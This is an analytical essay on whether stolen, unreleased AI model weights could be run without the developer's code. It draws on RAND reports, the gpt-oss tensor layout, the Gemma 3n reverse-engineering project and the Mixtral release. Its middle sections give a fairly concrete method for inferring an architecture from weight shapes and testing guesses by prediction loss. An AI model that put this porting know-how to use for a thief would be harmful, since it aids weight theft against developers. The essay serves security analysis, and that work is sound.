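# Running stolen unreleased AI models without the developer's software

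## What does a model need besides its weights in order to run?

A large language model is a computer system that continues text one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the weights, until the continuations become useful. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, and they are worth stealing because they are so expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports answers from 27 people at an AI security workshop, 21 of whom agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best of its day) from a US company before 2030.

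Weights are numbers, and a model needs software to run them. A developer uses its own software, much of it private. If the model is also unreleased, a thief may have no code for it, no manual, and no public version to check against. Experts disagree widely about how much extra work this creates, with published estimates ranging from none to millions of years of labour.

### From prompt to answer

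Besides its weights, a model needs a tokenizer, a fixed table with rules for using it, to turn text into numbers. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in the table. A chat model also works best with the chat format used in its training, which adds special tokens to mark where the system's instructions end, where the user's turn starts and where the answer should begin.

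Then the weights come in. Each token's number picks out one row of a large table, and that row, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, stands for the token from there on. The lists pass through dozens of layers. Much of the work in a layer has the form

$$y = f(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ is a grid of weights and $f$ is a simple fixed function, the activation function, that bends the result. (Without some such bend, a run of multiplications would collapse into a single one.) Other operations rescale the lists or let each token draw on the tokens before it. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The whole sequence of operations is the architecture, and the model code is the program that carries it out. For speed, that program hands the heavy steps to kernels, low-level programs that each perform one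 operation efficiently on a particular chip.

At the end, the last layer gives a score $z_i$ to every token in the tokenizer's table. Software turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws one token at random. This step is called sampling. The temperature $T$ is a setting that somebody chose: a low value nearly always yields the top-scoring token, a high value spreads the choice. The new token joins the end of the text, and the calculation repeats until a token that means "stop" comes up. The tokenizer turns the numbers back into words.

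Two more programs surround this loop. The serving engine loads the model, groups requests from many users so the chips stay busy, and manages the chips' memory. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so it can work as an agent. When the model outputs a request to run a program or open a file, the scaffold does so, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A long coding task can take hundreds of these rounds.

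| Step | What does it | Does a plain weight file contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning text into tokens and back | Tokenizer | No. The file has a row of numbers for each token, without the text that the row stands for |
| Marking who is speaking | Chat format | No |
| Performing the operations in order | Model code | Only indirectly, through the names and shapes of the arrays |
| Supplying scaling constants, routing rules and sampling values | Configuration | Usually not |
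| Doing the arithmetic quickly on a given chip | Kernels | No |
| Serving many requests at once | Serving engine | No |
| Giving the model tools and repeated steps | Scaffold | No |

Everything in the middle column is the software stack.

The right-hand column depends on the file format. Open models usually use *Safetensors*. *Choosing the right format for your AI model*, a guide on a Google developer forum, says that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, uses it by default for most large models. According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, a file has a short header followed by the raw numbers. The header lists the name, number type, shape and file position of each array, or tensor, and can also include free text. For example, the blog post *Transposing tensor files* shows an array called "fc.weight" with shape 10 by 784. A practised reader could infer that this is probably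 the last step of a program that recognises handwritten numerals, because "fc" is common shorthand for a fully connected layer, 784 is the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and there are ten digits. But the header has no entry for the activation function.

Daily Dose of DS's *6 LLM deployment formats in production* notes that safetensors files still need the model code and a tokenizer alongside, whereas GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, packs the weights, tokenizer and chat format into one file. Someone who steals "the weights" may therefore get the tokenizer and chat format too, depending on how the developer packaged them. But even a GGUF file works only if the program that opens it already includes code for that family of models, and outside programs wouldn't have that code for a design nobody outside the developer has seen.

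### What changes when the model is unreleased

A company that publishes a model's weights normally wants people to use them, so it also publishes the tokenizer, the configuration and some account of the architecture. A company that sells access without publishing the weights reveals less, but anyone can send its service a prompt and keep the answer. Developers can use those answers as reference outputs, which are known correct results for testing a port (a reimplementation of the model for other software or chips).

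An unreleased model comes with neither, and there may be no published benchmark score to match. A thief whose port writes fluent English would struggle to tell whether it performs as the developer intended or somewhat worse.

An unreleased model's weights and settings may also keep changing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in data centres, describes the weights that a company serves to customers as stable over millions of requests. By contrast, in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the developer of the fictional model Agent-2 never really finishes training it and updates its weights every day. The prompts, sampling values and tools for such a model would presumably change as well, so a thief could end up with settings that are weeks older than the weights.

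An unreleased model may already be in use inside the company that built it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2's developer keeps the model in-house to speed up its own research, which requires a complete working stack. A note in the scenario puts the usual gap between internal results and public release at a few months, after which the thief can pay for access and get reference outputs. But waiting would defeat most of the purpose of the theft, so the delay matters more to the thief than the money. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model before its release if it greatly accelerates AI research, and perhaps not much if it doesn't.

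### First run, parity and scale

"Getting the model to run" covers at least three achievements, and people who argue about stolen weights often have different ones in mind.

A port reaches first run when it produces coherent output. This is easy to recognise, since broken arithmetic tends to produce gibberish. It reaches parity when it performs as well as the developer's own system, including on long tasks with tools. Parity is much harder to recognise without reference outputs, because a small error in a setting might reduce accuracy while the prose still looks fine. The port reaches scale when it serves many users or agents at an affordable cost, which depends mainly on the kernels, serving engine and chips.

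How closely a thief must match the developer's performance depends on what the thief wants the model for. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model with its safety training removed might settle for a single slow copy. A laboratory that wants to speed up its own research needs to run many copies. In AI 2027, the developer runs 200,000 copies of a later model, Agent-3, at once. A thief with the same weights but only one slow copy would get very little of that benefit.

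### What was taken, and by whom

What was stolen matters as much as the thief's goal. In the weights-only scenario, the thief has the arrays, perhaps with their names, and nothing else from the developer. In the partial-code scenario, the thief also has some of the software, for example the model code without the kernels or the scaffold, or an old version of everything. In the whole-stack scenario, the thief has all the software the developer uses and lacks only its hardware and staff.

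Thieves also differ in expertise and hardware. One kind is a state-backed AI laboratory, with engineers who build and serve its own large models and chips to run them on. The other is a criminal group with neither. According to Dean's summary of RAND's attacker classes, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states can have a budget of up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people, while a well-known criminal gang can have up to $1 million and about ten experienced professionals. Those resources are for breaking in, which takes different skills from rebuilding a language model. A gang also doesn't normally own the racks of specialised chips needed just to hold terabytes of weights in memory.

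A state does not automatically count as the first kind. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use from them because it has no notable AI project to apply them to. A government in that position that stole weights would also have more in common with the criminal group, at least until it hired engineers and found chips.

### Why the estimates differ so much

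*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), makes the strongest claim, that a thief who holds a frontier model's weights has "immediate, deployable capability" and can use the model or fine-tune it (adjust it with further training) without doing any more research. *CloakLM* makes much the same assumption, that a competitor could serve stolen weights at "negligible marginal cost".

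In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the original poster asked whether thieves who stole an unreleased frontier model with no public information would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One commenter was fairly optimistic about the thieves' chances, arguing that the names and sizes of the tensors would reveal a good deal and that, if the activation function were a standard one, a thief could try each candidate and compare the results. The same commenter suspected that the model might still more or less work with the wrong function, though its outputs would not match the original's. Another commenter guessed that, from a list of named tensors alone, the job could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained, with most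 of that time spent reinventing algorithms. For comparison, the commenter noted that Gemma, Google's family of open models, took a decent amount of effort to get working properly even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation.

Ten engineers could finish the low end of that range, twenty person-months, in two months, while a million person-years would take a thousand engineers a thousand years. The commenter gave no derivation for either figure, and the upper one looks too high for any model that people designed. Dean puts the staff of the leading US company at about 1,000 in 2024 and forecasts that some 2,000 people will have access to its important secrets by the end of 2026. Ten years of work by 2,000 people is 20,000 person-years, and it would be odd if working out a design with the finished weights in hand took fifty times as much work. That could change if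 AI systems designed the model. In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, which amounts to 1.5 million person-years of coding every year. For today's models, I read "millions" to mean that a sufficiently strange architecture might prevent the thief from ever running the model.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different thefts. The LessWrong estimate is for weights only, and the commenter who made it called that scenario unrealistic because thieves would probably get important parts of the code too. The person who had asked the question concluded that "steal the weights" must be shorthand for stealing the weights plus whatever else it takes to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues seem to use the phrase that way. In the passage, they contrast weights, which are useful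 at once, with stolen research ideas, which become useful only after more work. Elsewhere they list scaffolds, expert routing and quantization (storing weights as less precise numbers to save memory) among the valuable know-how that exists apart from the finished model, and they say such know-how could be crucial for scaling a deployment. Their claim that stolen weights are useful at once holds for a well-equipped laboratory that has the whole stack, and is roughly right for one that has part of the code if the model's architecture is conventional, but it doesn't hold for a laboratory that has only the weights.

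RAND's earlier report states its assumptions more explicitly. It names "only two prerequisites" for abusing stolen weights: computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture. It doesn't list the tokenizer, the chat format or the scaffold. The cost estimate also assumes reasonably efficient serving software, which someone who stole only the weights would have to write or adapt. RAND argues that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many more employees know it, and that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. The report therefore assumes the thief has something close to partial code, and it leaves the protection of source code out of scope.

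Sella Nevo, an author of both RAND reports, conceded a little more in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo said that a thief can't always fully infer the architecture from the weights and needs some understanding of machine learning, but called these "fairly small potatoes" beside producing the weights. The comparison surely holds for money, since ten engineers working for half a year might cost a few million dollars, against the hundreds of millions that Nevo estimated a thief would save. Whether it holds for time is less clear, because Dean puts the American lead over China at around six months, and a port that took half a year would use up all of it.

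Dean's forecast has no step for this work. It estimates when companies will be able to protect their weights and, separately, their algorithmic secrets, and it treats a successful theft of weights as a gain for the thief. The AI 2027 scenario, which the forecast supports, includes some delay. Chinese spies have been "stealing code from time to time" before they take Agent-2, and afterwards the Chinese laboratory "scrambles" to get the model running efficiently. A footnote attributes the difficulty to weaker and more varied chips and to the lack of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors. With Agent-2's help, the laboratory mostly overcomes these problems "within a month or so".

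That one-month estimate is for a state-backed laboratory with partial code, and it covers only the last stage, getting the model to run at scale. Agent-2 can't help fix the software until it runs well enough to write good code, so the scenario assumes from the start that the model already runs, and at something near parity.

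## How much of a model's design can be read from its weights?

A thief who has only the weights must first write a program that applies the arrays in the right order, with the right functions between them. The names and shapes of the arrays reveal some of this. Anyone can check how much by comparing what they can infer from an openly released model's arrays with what the developer published.

### What the shapes give away

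OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture of experts, in August 2025. Suppose an engineer had only its named weight arrays. One array has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, and its name includes "embed_tokens", according to the code documentation of vLLM, an open serving engine. Each row represents one token, so the tokenizer's table has 201,088 entries, and the length of a row, 2,880, is the model's width. Most of the other arrays' names include a layer number from 0 to 35, so the model has 36 layers. Each layer has a router matrix that turns 2,880 numbers into 128 scores, one per expert, and the expert arrays come in 128 slices.

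The engineer can check this reading by adding everything up. The table gives the unpacked shapes because the released files store the expert matrices in compressed form.

| Arrays | Shape of each | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output token tables (one of each) | 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 |
| Attention, query and output matrices (36 of each) | 2,880 × 4,096 | 0.85 |
| Attention, key and value matrices (36 of each) | 2,880 × 512 | 0.11 |
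| Routers (36) | 2,880 × 128 | 0.01 |
| Experts, first matrix (36) | 128 × 2,880 × 5,760 | 76.44 |
| Experts, second matrix (36) | 128 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 38.22 |

The sum is 116.79 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the total at 116.83 billion, so the sum is missing about 40 million numbers. Nearly all of them are biases, which the model adds to a matrix's outputs, one per output. Each expert has 8,640 biases (5,760 + 2,880), and with 128 experts in each of 36 layers, that makes 39.8 million.

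The file sizes provide a second check. vLLM's names for the expert arrays end in "blocks" and "scales", which suggests groups of low-precision numbers that share a scaling factor. If 32 four-bit numbers share one eight-bit scale, each number takes 4.25 bits, which is OpenAI's figure. At that rate, the expert matrices take 56.7 gibibytes. The remaining parameters, at 16 bits each, take 4.0 gibibytes, which brings the total close to the published 60.8.

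An engineer can also learn details from the names that the shapes alone don't show. The first expert matrix has "gate_up" in its name, a term engineers commonly use for a design in which half of the outputs (the gate) control how much of the other half (the up values) gets through. That explains why the first matrix has 5,760 outputs while the second takes in only 2,880. The second matrix is square, so its shape doesn't show which side is the input.

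The size of a small array can reveal how many attention heads a model has. Heads are parallel units in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. In gpt-oss, the query matrix has 4,096 outputs, which could belong to 64 heads of 64 numbers each or 32 heads of 128. But the model also has one learned number per head that lets the head attend to nothing. Each layer has 64 of these numbers, so it has 64 heads.

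This kind of reading also works on models other than gpt-oss. The online registry of Ollama, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, lists the arrays of a 2026 mixture-of-experts model. The model's token table is 2,048 by 248,320 and an expert array is 2,048 by 512 by 256, so the model's width is 2,048 and it has 256 experts, each 512 numbers wide inside. The LessWrong commenter who expected names and sizes to reveal a good deal was right about the dimensions.

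### What the shapes leave open

The same Ollama entry separately lists settings, including the number of experts each token uses, which is eight. For gpt-oss-120b the number is four, but the arrays would look identical if it were two or sixteen. OpenAI also publishes the number of weights used to process each token, 5.13 billion, and only four experts per layer fit that total. A thief with an unreleased model would have no such figure from which to work out the number of experts.

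The router's scores also have to become mixing proportions. In gpt-oss, if $r_i$ is the score of expert $i$ and $S$ is the set of the four highest-scoring experts, each of the four gets the share

$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

so the shares always add up to one. A designer could instead have divided by the sum over all 128 experts, which would make the combined output smaller. Outsiders faced much the same question over Mixtral, an open model that arrived without code in 2023.

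The activation function is another blank, and in gpt-oss it is an odd one. OpenAI calls it "unconventional". The code in Docs.rs' *hanzo-engine 0.6.1*, software written outside OpenAI, computes it as

$$(u + 1)\, g\, \sigma(\alpha g)$$

where $g$ is the gate value, $u$ is the up value, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before that, the code caps $g$ at a limit and holds $u$ between plus and minus the same limit. A course handout from Oakland University gives the limit as 7.0. The common version of this function has no "+1" and no limit, and its $\alpha$ is 1. An engineer who recognised the gated design and filled in the usual formula would be wrong in three places at once.

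How a model tracks position is even harder to read from its weights, because the method gpt-oss uses has no weights. It rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. The rotation speed is a setting, and so is YaRN, the adjustment that extends the model's range from the 4,096 tokens in the Oakland handout to 131,072. Half the layers use only the last 128 tokens and the other half use all the preceding text, but both kinds have arrays of the same shape, so the shapes don't show which layers are which. The pattern also varies between models. In the settings for Ollama's *olmo-3:7b-think-q8_0*, three layers in a row have a 4,096-token window and the next has no window.

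Each layer also rescales its numbers to a standard size, a step called normalization. gpt-oss does this before attention and before the experts. The arrays used in this step are 2,880 numbers long and would be the same length if it came afterwards, so the order can't be read from their length. The arrays' names might indicate the order, or they might just be "norm".

Constant multipliers also leave no visible sign in the weight arrays. Another model in the Ollama registry, a small mixture of 32 experts, multiplies its token rows by 12 and its attention scores by 0.015625, or 1/64. The usual multiplier for attention scores is one over the square root of the head size. For heads of 64 numbers that would be 1/8, so anyone who followed convention would make the scores eight times too large.

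### Testing guesses on ordinary text

The thief can test such guesses without any reference outputs. Training makes a model good at predicting the next token, and one can measure how good it is on any text whose continuation is known. The usual measure is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spread its bets evenly over gpt-oss's 201,088 tokens would score about 12.2. A good model scores somewhere around 2 on ordinary prose, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%.

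Training fitted every weight to one particular sequence of operations. If a port uses a different function, later layers receive values unlike any they received in training, and the predictions get worse. Correcting a wrong guess therefore usually lowers $L$. The test requires only a few pages of known text and the tokenizer, whose absence is a separate problem.

This test can miss errors. A short passage cannot reveal whether some layers look back only 128 tokens, and a limit of 7.0 has no effect on text where the numbers never reach 7. The score is also less informative for a model that has had extensive later training as a chatbot, because that training aimed at useful answers rather than predicting ordinary prose. Nor does a low score prove that a port matches the original, since one that scores 2.05 might be perfect or might have one constant slightly wrong.

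The length of the search depends mostly on whether the engineer can test each guess separately. Suppose there are $k$ choices with two options each. If each choice changes the error separately, the engineer can try the alternative for each one, keep whichever scores better, and finish after about $k$ tests. If the output is equally bad until every choice is right, no single correction helps, and the engineer may have to try all $2^k$ combinations. For 20 choices, the first search takes about 20 tests and the second takes up to 1,048,576. At a minute per test, run one after another, that is about twenty minutes for the first and up to two years for the second.

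The second case is a real possibility in a deep network. A wrong activation function in gpt-oss would introduce errors in each of 36 layers, and with two such mistakes, the output could still be noise after one was fixed.

Most real searches should need far fewer tests than the worst case, because choices tend to interact in small groups. For example, the three oddities in the gpt-oss activation function probably affect each other more than they affect the attention windows. If 20 choices fall into five independent groups of four, the worst case is $5 \times 2^4 = 80$ tests.

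Engineers also know which options are common. If the conventional option is right 90% of the time for each of the 20 choices, independently, the 211 combinations with at most two unconventional choices include the right answer 68% of the time. Allowing a third raises the number of combinations to 1,351 and the chance of success to 87%. These figures hold even if correcting only some of the wrong choices produces no measurable improvement. A well-equipped laboratory could run 1,351 short tests in about a day, though writing correct code for each option would probably take longer.

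Numerical constants have more than two possible values, but they are often easier to find because the error tends to change smoothly near the right value.

### Operations that are not on the menu

That arithmetic assumes that the list of options includes the right one, which it often does. Hugging Face's documentation for gpt-oss names several standard activation functions that a user can set in the configuration. The full list of known designs is much longer and includes some that look nothing like a standard model.

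One mixture-of-experts model in the Ollama registry, with 128 experts, has no attention arrays in its first layer, which instead has arrays named "ssm_a", "ssm_dt" and "ssm_conv1d". SSM stands for state-space model, a published type of design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. The "ssm_conv1d" array is 4 by 6,144, so it presumably blends each token with the three before it. Someone who had never built such a model could look up the name and find working code.

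It is harder to see from the weights that a model runs the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, described several of these looped models in September 2026. Nanbeige4.2-3B stores 22 layers and passes the text through them twice, for 44 steps. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. An engineer who counted the layers in the Nanbeige files would get 22 and might well write a program that stopped after one pass. The output would be poor, and changing the activation function or the constants would not fix it. Looping has been publicly known since 2018, and an engineer who thought of it would need only a few tests to find the number of passes.

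The kind of model a thief would want may use looping. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but Raschka thinks it highly likely. Some looped designs would leave a trace in the files, because they use a small trained component, with its own arrays, to set the number of passes for each token.

If a model uses an operation that nobody outside the developer has thought of, every option on the list scores badly. The error then shows that something is wrong but doesn't reveal what the missing operation is. Infinitely many functions could take in a list of 2,880 numbers and return another, and the shapes of the weights rule out very few of them.

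How much an unknown operation matters depends on where it sits in the model. Most current models add the result of each step to a running total, so leaving out a minor side branch might make the predictions worse without ruining them. The engineer would then have a partly working model and one unexplained array. If the unknown operation replaced attention throughout, the engineer would not have even a partly working model to start from. The huge range in the LessWrong estimate makes more sense given that trying known operations would take months at most, while there is no obvious upper limit on how long it would take to reinvent a secret one.

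Frontier developers publish less than they used to, so publicly known operations may lag behind those used internally. But secret operations are usually variations on public ones, and developers usually choose array names that their colleagues will understand.

### Gemma 3n: a partial test

Google unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on this question when it released a preview of Gemma 3n, a small open model for phones, on 20 May 2025. Google had compiled the files, translating the model into low-level instructions for its own software. The files ran in Google's app, and users on the technology forum Hacker News were soon comparing how fast the model ran on their phones. One asked why companies were still launching models without a simple Python example or support for llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models.

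Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* credited the model's low memory use to an unfamiliar part of its design, called "Per-Layer Embeddings". Besides the usual row of numbers for each token, Gemma 3n looks up a small extra row for each layer. Looking up a row takes little work, so the tables holding these extra rows can stay in slower storage. The two versions have 5 and 8 billion weights but need only about as much fast memory as models with 2 and 4 billion.

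An engineer with the username antimatter15 set out to reconstruct the rest. According to SourcePulse's automated project summary, *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, the engineer found that the release was an ordinary zip archive of compiled parts, read their instructions with a public tool, and had Claude and Gemini interpret them and draft equivalent code in PyTorch, the standard library for building models.

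The project recovered a fair amount of the design. It found that the model uses the same table for its input and output. It also identified LAuReL, a side branch that squeezes each token's list of numbers through a narrow bottleneck and expands it again. The bottleneck is visible in the shapes of the weight matrices. A full matrix for a list of 2,048 numbers has about 4.2 million weights, while a pair of matrices with a bottleneck of 64 has about 262,000, which is the sixteenfold saving mentioned in the summary. Google researchers had published LAuReL the year before, so it was among the known designs the project could look for.

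The project also got at least one thing wrong. It guessed that the image-reading part was based on MobileNetV4, then the latest public version of a Google design. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) identifies it as MobileNet-V5, which outsiders could not have named because it only came out with the full release.

The port did not run. SourcePulse describes the code as largely drafted by AI and in need of further work, and says the engineer asked others to help make it runnable. On 26 June, 37 days after the preview, Google released the model in a standard form, with support in all the main libraries. The same day, Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025) named the unusual parts in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, among them AltUp, which the summary of the reconstruction doesn't mention. AltUp keeps several versions of each token's list and does the heavy computation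 on only one of them in each layer. A copy of the llama.cpp code on Hex, a site for software packages, has an AltUp array whose third dimension is the number of versions minus one, a clue that is obvious once one knows how AltUp works.

Even with the right operations, the constants can go wrong. pccx's *Gemma 3N — LAuReL and PLE Calibration Modules*, a set of notes by outside developers, gives the rule for joining the side branch to attention:

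$$x_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{Attention}(x) + \text{LAuReL}(x_{\text{norm}})}{\sqrt{2}}$$

No array contains the square root of two or records that LAuReL takes the normalized list $x_{\text{norm}}$ as its input. According to the notes, if either detail is wrong, the model still runs but its output "drifts silently".

The engineer had more to go on than a thief with only the weights would, because the compiled files contained the operations in order and Google's app could supply reference outputs, so the result is discouraging for thieves. But this was a personal project on a free model, everyone expected Google to release proper code soon, and work on it seems to have stopped within weeks. It shows what one person managed in their spare time with the AI models of mid-2025. A laboratory with a hundred engineers and a stolen frontier model would put in much more effort, and would have the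 help of AI models that have improved enormously since then.

Gemma 3n's design was hard to understand even with working code available. In November 2025, nearly five months after the full release, Perone (2025) published slides on the architecture because information about it was "still very scarce". This might not matter to a thief who only wanted the model's answers, since running a model takes less understanding than changing it.

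### What AI models can read in weights

In November 2026 three groups reported on a more direct approach, giving the weights to an AI model and asking what they do. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT were the first, with a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network was for, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. They call this weight-space programming. Astra identified the game that each of four game-playing networks played. It also rewrote 3.5% of the weights in the controller of a simulated car that kept stalling on a ramp, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

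The earlier work reported only one to four attempts at most tasks, with no controls for lucky guesses. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated it using Claude Opus 5.5 and mostly different networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made several attempts at most reading tasks. He also included ten untrained networks as a trap, and Claude recognised all of them.

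Claude's results at reading designs from weights were mixed. Four networks, each trained on a different Atari game, had identical shapes: 128 inputs for the console's memory and 18 outputs for the possible moves. Claude named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts and identified three of the four games. Published lists of which byte of memory holds which object in many Atari games gave it some help. When given the middle layers of small language models, Claude included the head that copies earlier text among its answers in all 15 runs. When asked which language those models had learned from, it answered English all 15 times, though the three models had learned from English, romanised Japanese and Python code. For networks trained on simple control tasks, it named the well-known benchmark with the matching number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 runs, even though Kundu had padded the networks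 to disguise them.

An AI that worked this way on stolen weights would tend to suggest the best-known design that fits their shapes. That is what the thief needs if the model is conventional, but if it uses a secret operation, the AI would give a confident wrong answer, much like the MobileNetV4 guess.

Claude was better at repairing networks. One set of edits raised a controller's success rate at driving a car up a hill from 0% to 100%, and another raised a hovering lunar lander's success rate from 0% to 85.6%. Every network that Claude repaired this way, or wrote from scratch for the same kind of task, implemented a textbook controller, so these successes also relied on known designs.

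Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open language model that tends to reason in circles until it reaches its length limit. Takehi's group had Astra raise its score on the MATH-500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights. In Kundu's version, Claude raised it from 6.7% to 58.1%. Astra removed an internal cause of the looping, whereas Claude adjusted only the output by rescaling the last normalization step and changing the scores of two tokens, "Wait" and the one that ends the reasoning. The rescaling alone, which has the same effect as a different sampling temperature, raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. This gain of about 15 points from one multiplier at the end of the model gives some idea of how much accuracy a thief could lose by getting such a multiplier wrong.

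*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that such repairs are unreliable. Astra made 16 attempts to improve either Qwen3.5-0.8B or the larger Qwen3.5-9B, each with up to 50 requests to run the model and see the results. The best mathematics edit changed 1,023 numbers and gained 29.45 points, but two repeats of the same search gained 27.30 and 5.00. In six of the 16 attempts, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any change helped. One edit to the larger model gained 29.69 points on the practice problems but lost 0.35 on the real test. A thief who judged a port by a small set of problems could likewise overestimate how well it works.

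The AI models in these studies had information and working code that a thief might lack. In the language-model repairs, they could run the model they were repairing, so someone had already supplied the tokenizer and correct code for every operation. Hu and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and let Astra see individual token probabilities and the numbers passing between layers. Kundu told Claude the format of each network's inputs and outputs. Claude also had the vocabulary when it identified the more flattering of two versions of a small Gemma model in all six runs.

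The Atari networks were also far smaller than models such as gpt-oss-120b. Each had 13,586 weights, and printing them as text took at least 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, gpt-oss-120b would take about 300 billion tokens, far more than any model can read at once. An AI would have to write programs to examine that many weights, as Claude and Astra already did with the language models.

None of these studies tested whether an AI could identify an operation that had been removed from a model's code. Such a test would most closely match the thief's problem and would be easy to run on an open model, although the AI's training data may well have included a description of the missing operation.

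## How quickly have outsiders run models that came without working code?

The closest cases to that test are models that reached the public with code missing, either because they leaked or because the developer released little besides the weights. All the cases below except Gemma 3n date from before 2025, when engineers had less capable libraries and much weaker AI models to help them.

| Model | What outsiders lacked | First outside run | Developer's own code | Quality reached |
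|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models, October 2022 | Very little, since the code leaked too | Within days | Leaked with the models | Nearly identical images once the settings matched |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Nothing needed to run it | At once | Public a week before the leak | Same as Meta's |
| Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Model code | 8–9 December | 11 December | Within 1.3 points of Mistral's scores on four benchmarks |
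| Mistral's miqu-1-70b, January 2024 | Full-precision weights and documentation | At once | Never | Close to a related Mistral service, by users' accounts |
| xAI's Grok-1, March 2024 | Fast serving software | At once, given enough chips | Same day as the weights | Same as xAI's, but slow |
| Google's Gemma 3n preview, May 2025 | Readable model code | The outside port did not run | 37 days later | None |

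Mixtral is the most informative of these cases because outsiders had to write a missing part of the model and could check their work against the developer's a few days later.

### Mixtral's weekend without code

On Friday 8 December 2023, the French company Mistral posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download with no explanation, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*. The download contained the weights, the tokenizer and a short settings file, but no program to run the model. The settings file gave the model's dimensions, the number of experts per layer (eight) and the number used for each token (two).

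Most of that program already existed. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), Mistral's paper on the model, describes the same design as Mistral 7B, an earlier open model, except that eight experts replace one block in each layer. Mistral had published code for the earlier model that September, and the developer of one volunteer port, *mixtral inference*, called it "largely based" on that code. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the model first appeared in Megablocks, a public library for training mixtures of experts, which gave a clue to the rest. So the engineers had to fill in one step, in which the router picks two experts and the model mixes their outputs.

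DiscoResearch, a volunteer group, uploaded its first files the same day. DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023), the port's public change log, has five entries for 8 December and ten for 9 December. AI News' *The Mixtral Rush* (2023), a digest of AI developers' chat rooms, counted 651 messages in the group's Mixtral channel. It also reported that the startup Fireworks AI was making a similar effort, and that somebody had already put the model on a commercial hosting site, where it ran on four Nvidia A100 chips. According to Interconnects, the first fine-tuned version appeared two days after the release, when there was still no official code.

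That code came on Monday 11 December. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced the model and a paid service that ran it, and gave benchmark results. Mistral also submitted changes to vLLM, a serving engine, so that it could run Mixtral efficiently. Hugging Face's main library, Transformers, gained support for Mixtral the same day. The change, *Adds support for the Mixtral MoE*, added 2,787 lines across 27 files, although many of these would have been tests, documentation and file conversion. Its log includes the entries "logits ok" and "add correct outputs". Logits are the scores a model gives each possible next token, so the engineers were apparently checking their version against known correct results.

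Over the weekend, the volunteers had nothing to check their work against, because Mistral had published no scores and offered no service to query. Someone with an unreleased model would be in much the same position.

### Two ways to mix the experts

The volunteers' first version got the mixing step wrong. In this step, as in gpt-oss, the program turns the router's scores $r_i$ into shares for the chosen experts. The engineer who first wrote this step followed the Megablocks code, which turns all eight scores into probabilities and then keeps the two largest. On 9 December the DiscoResearch port switched to choosing the two experts first and turning only their scores into probabilities, so that the two shares add up to one.

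Both rules choose the same experts and keep the same ratio between them. They differ in how much the experts contribute in total. If $S$ is the chosen pair, the first rule multiplies the combined output by

$$m = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{r_j}}$$

compared with the second. Suppose that six of the experts score zero and the other two score as follows.

| Scores of the best two experts | Shares if the program picks two first | Shares if it uses all eight | Total with all eight |
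|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.85 and 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.46 and 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.15 and 0.13 | 0.28 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the router scores some experts much higher than the rest, but when it scores them all almost equally, the chosen experts contribute barely a quarter of what they should. This shortfall varies from token to token, so no single constant could correct it, but dividing the two shares by their sum makes the rules give the same result.

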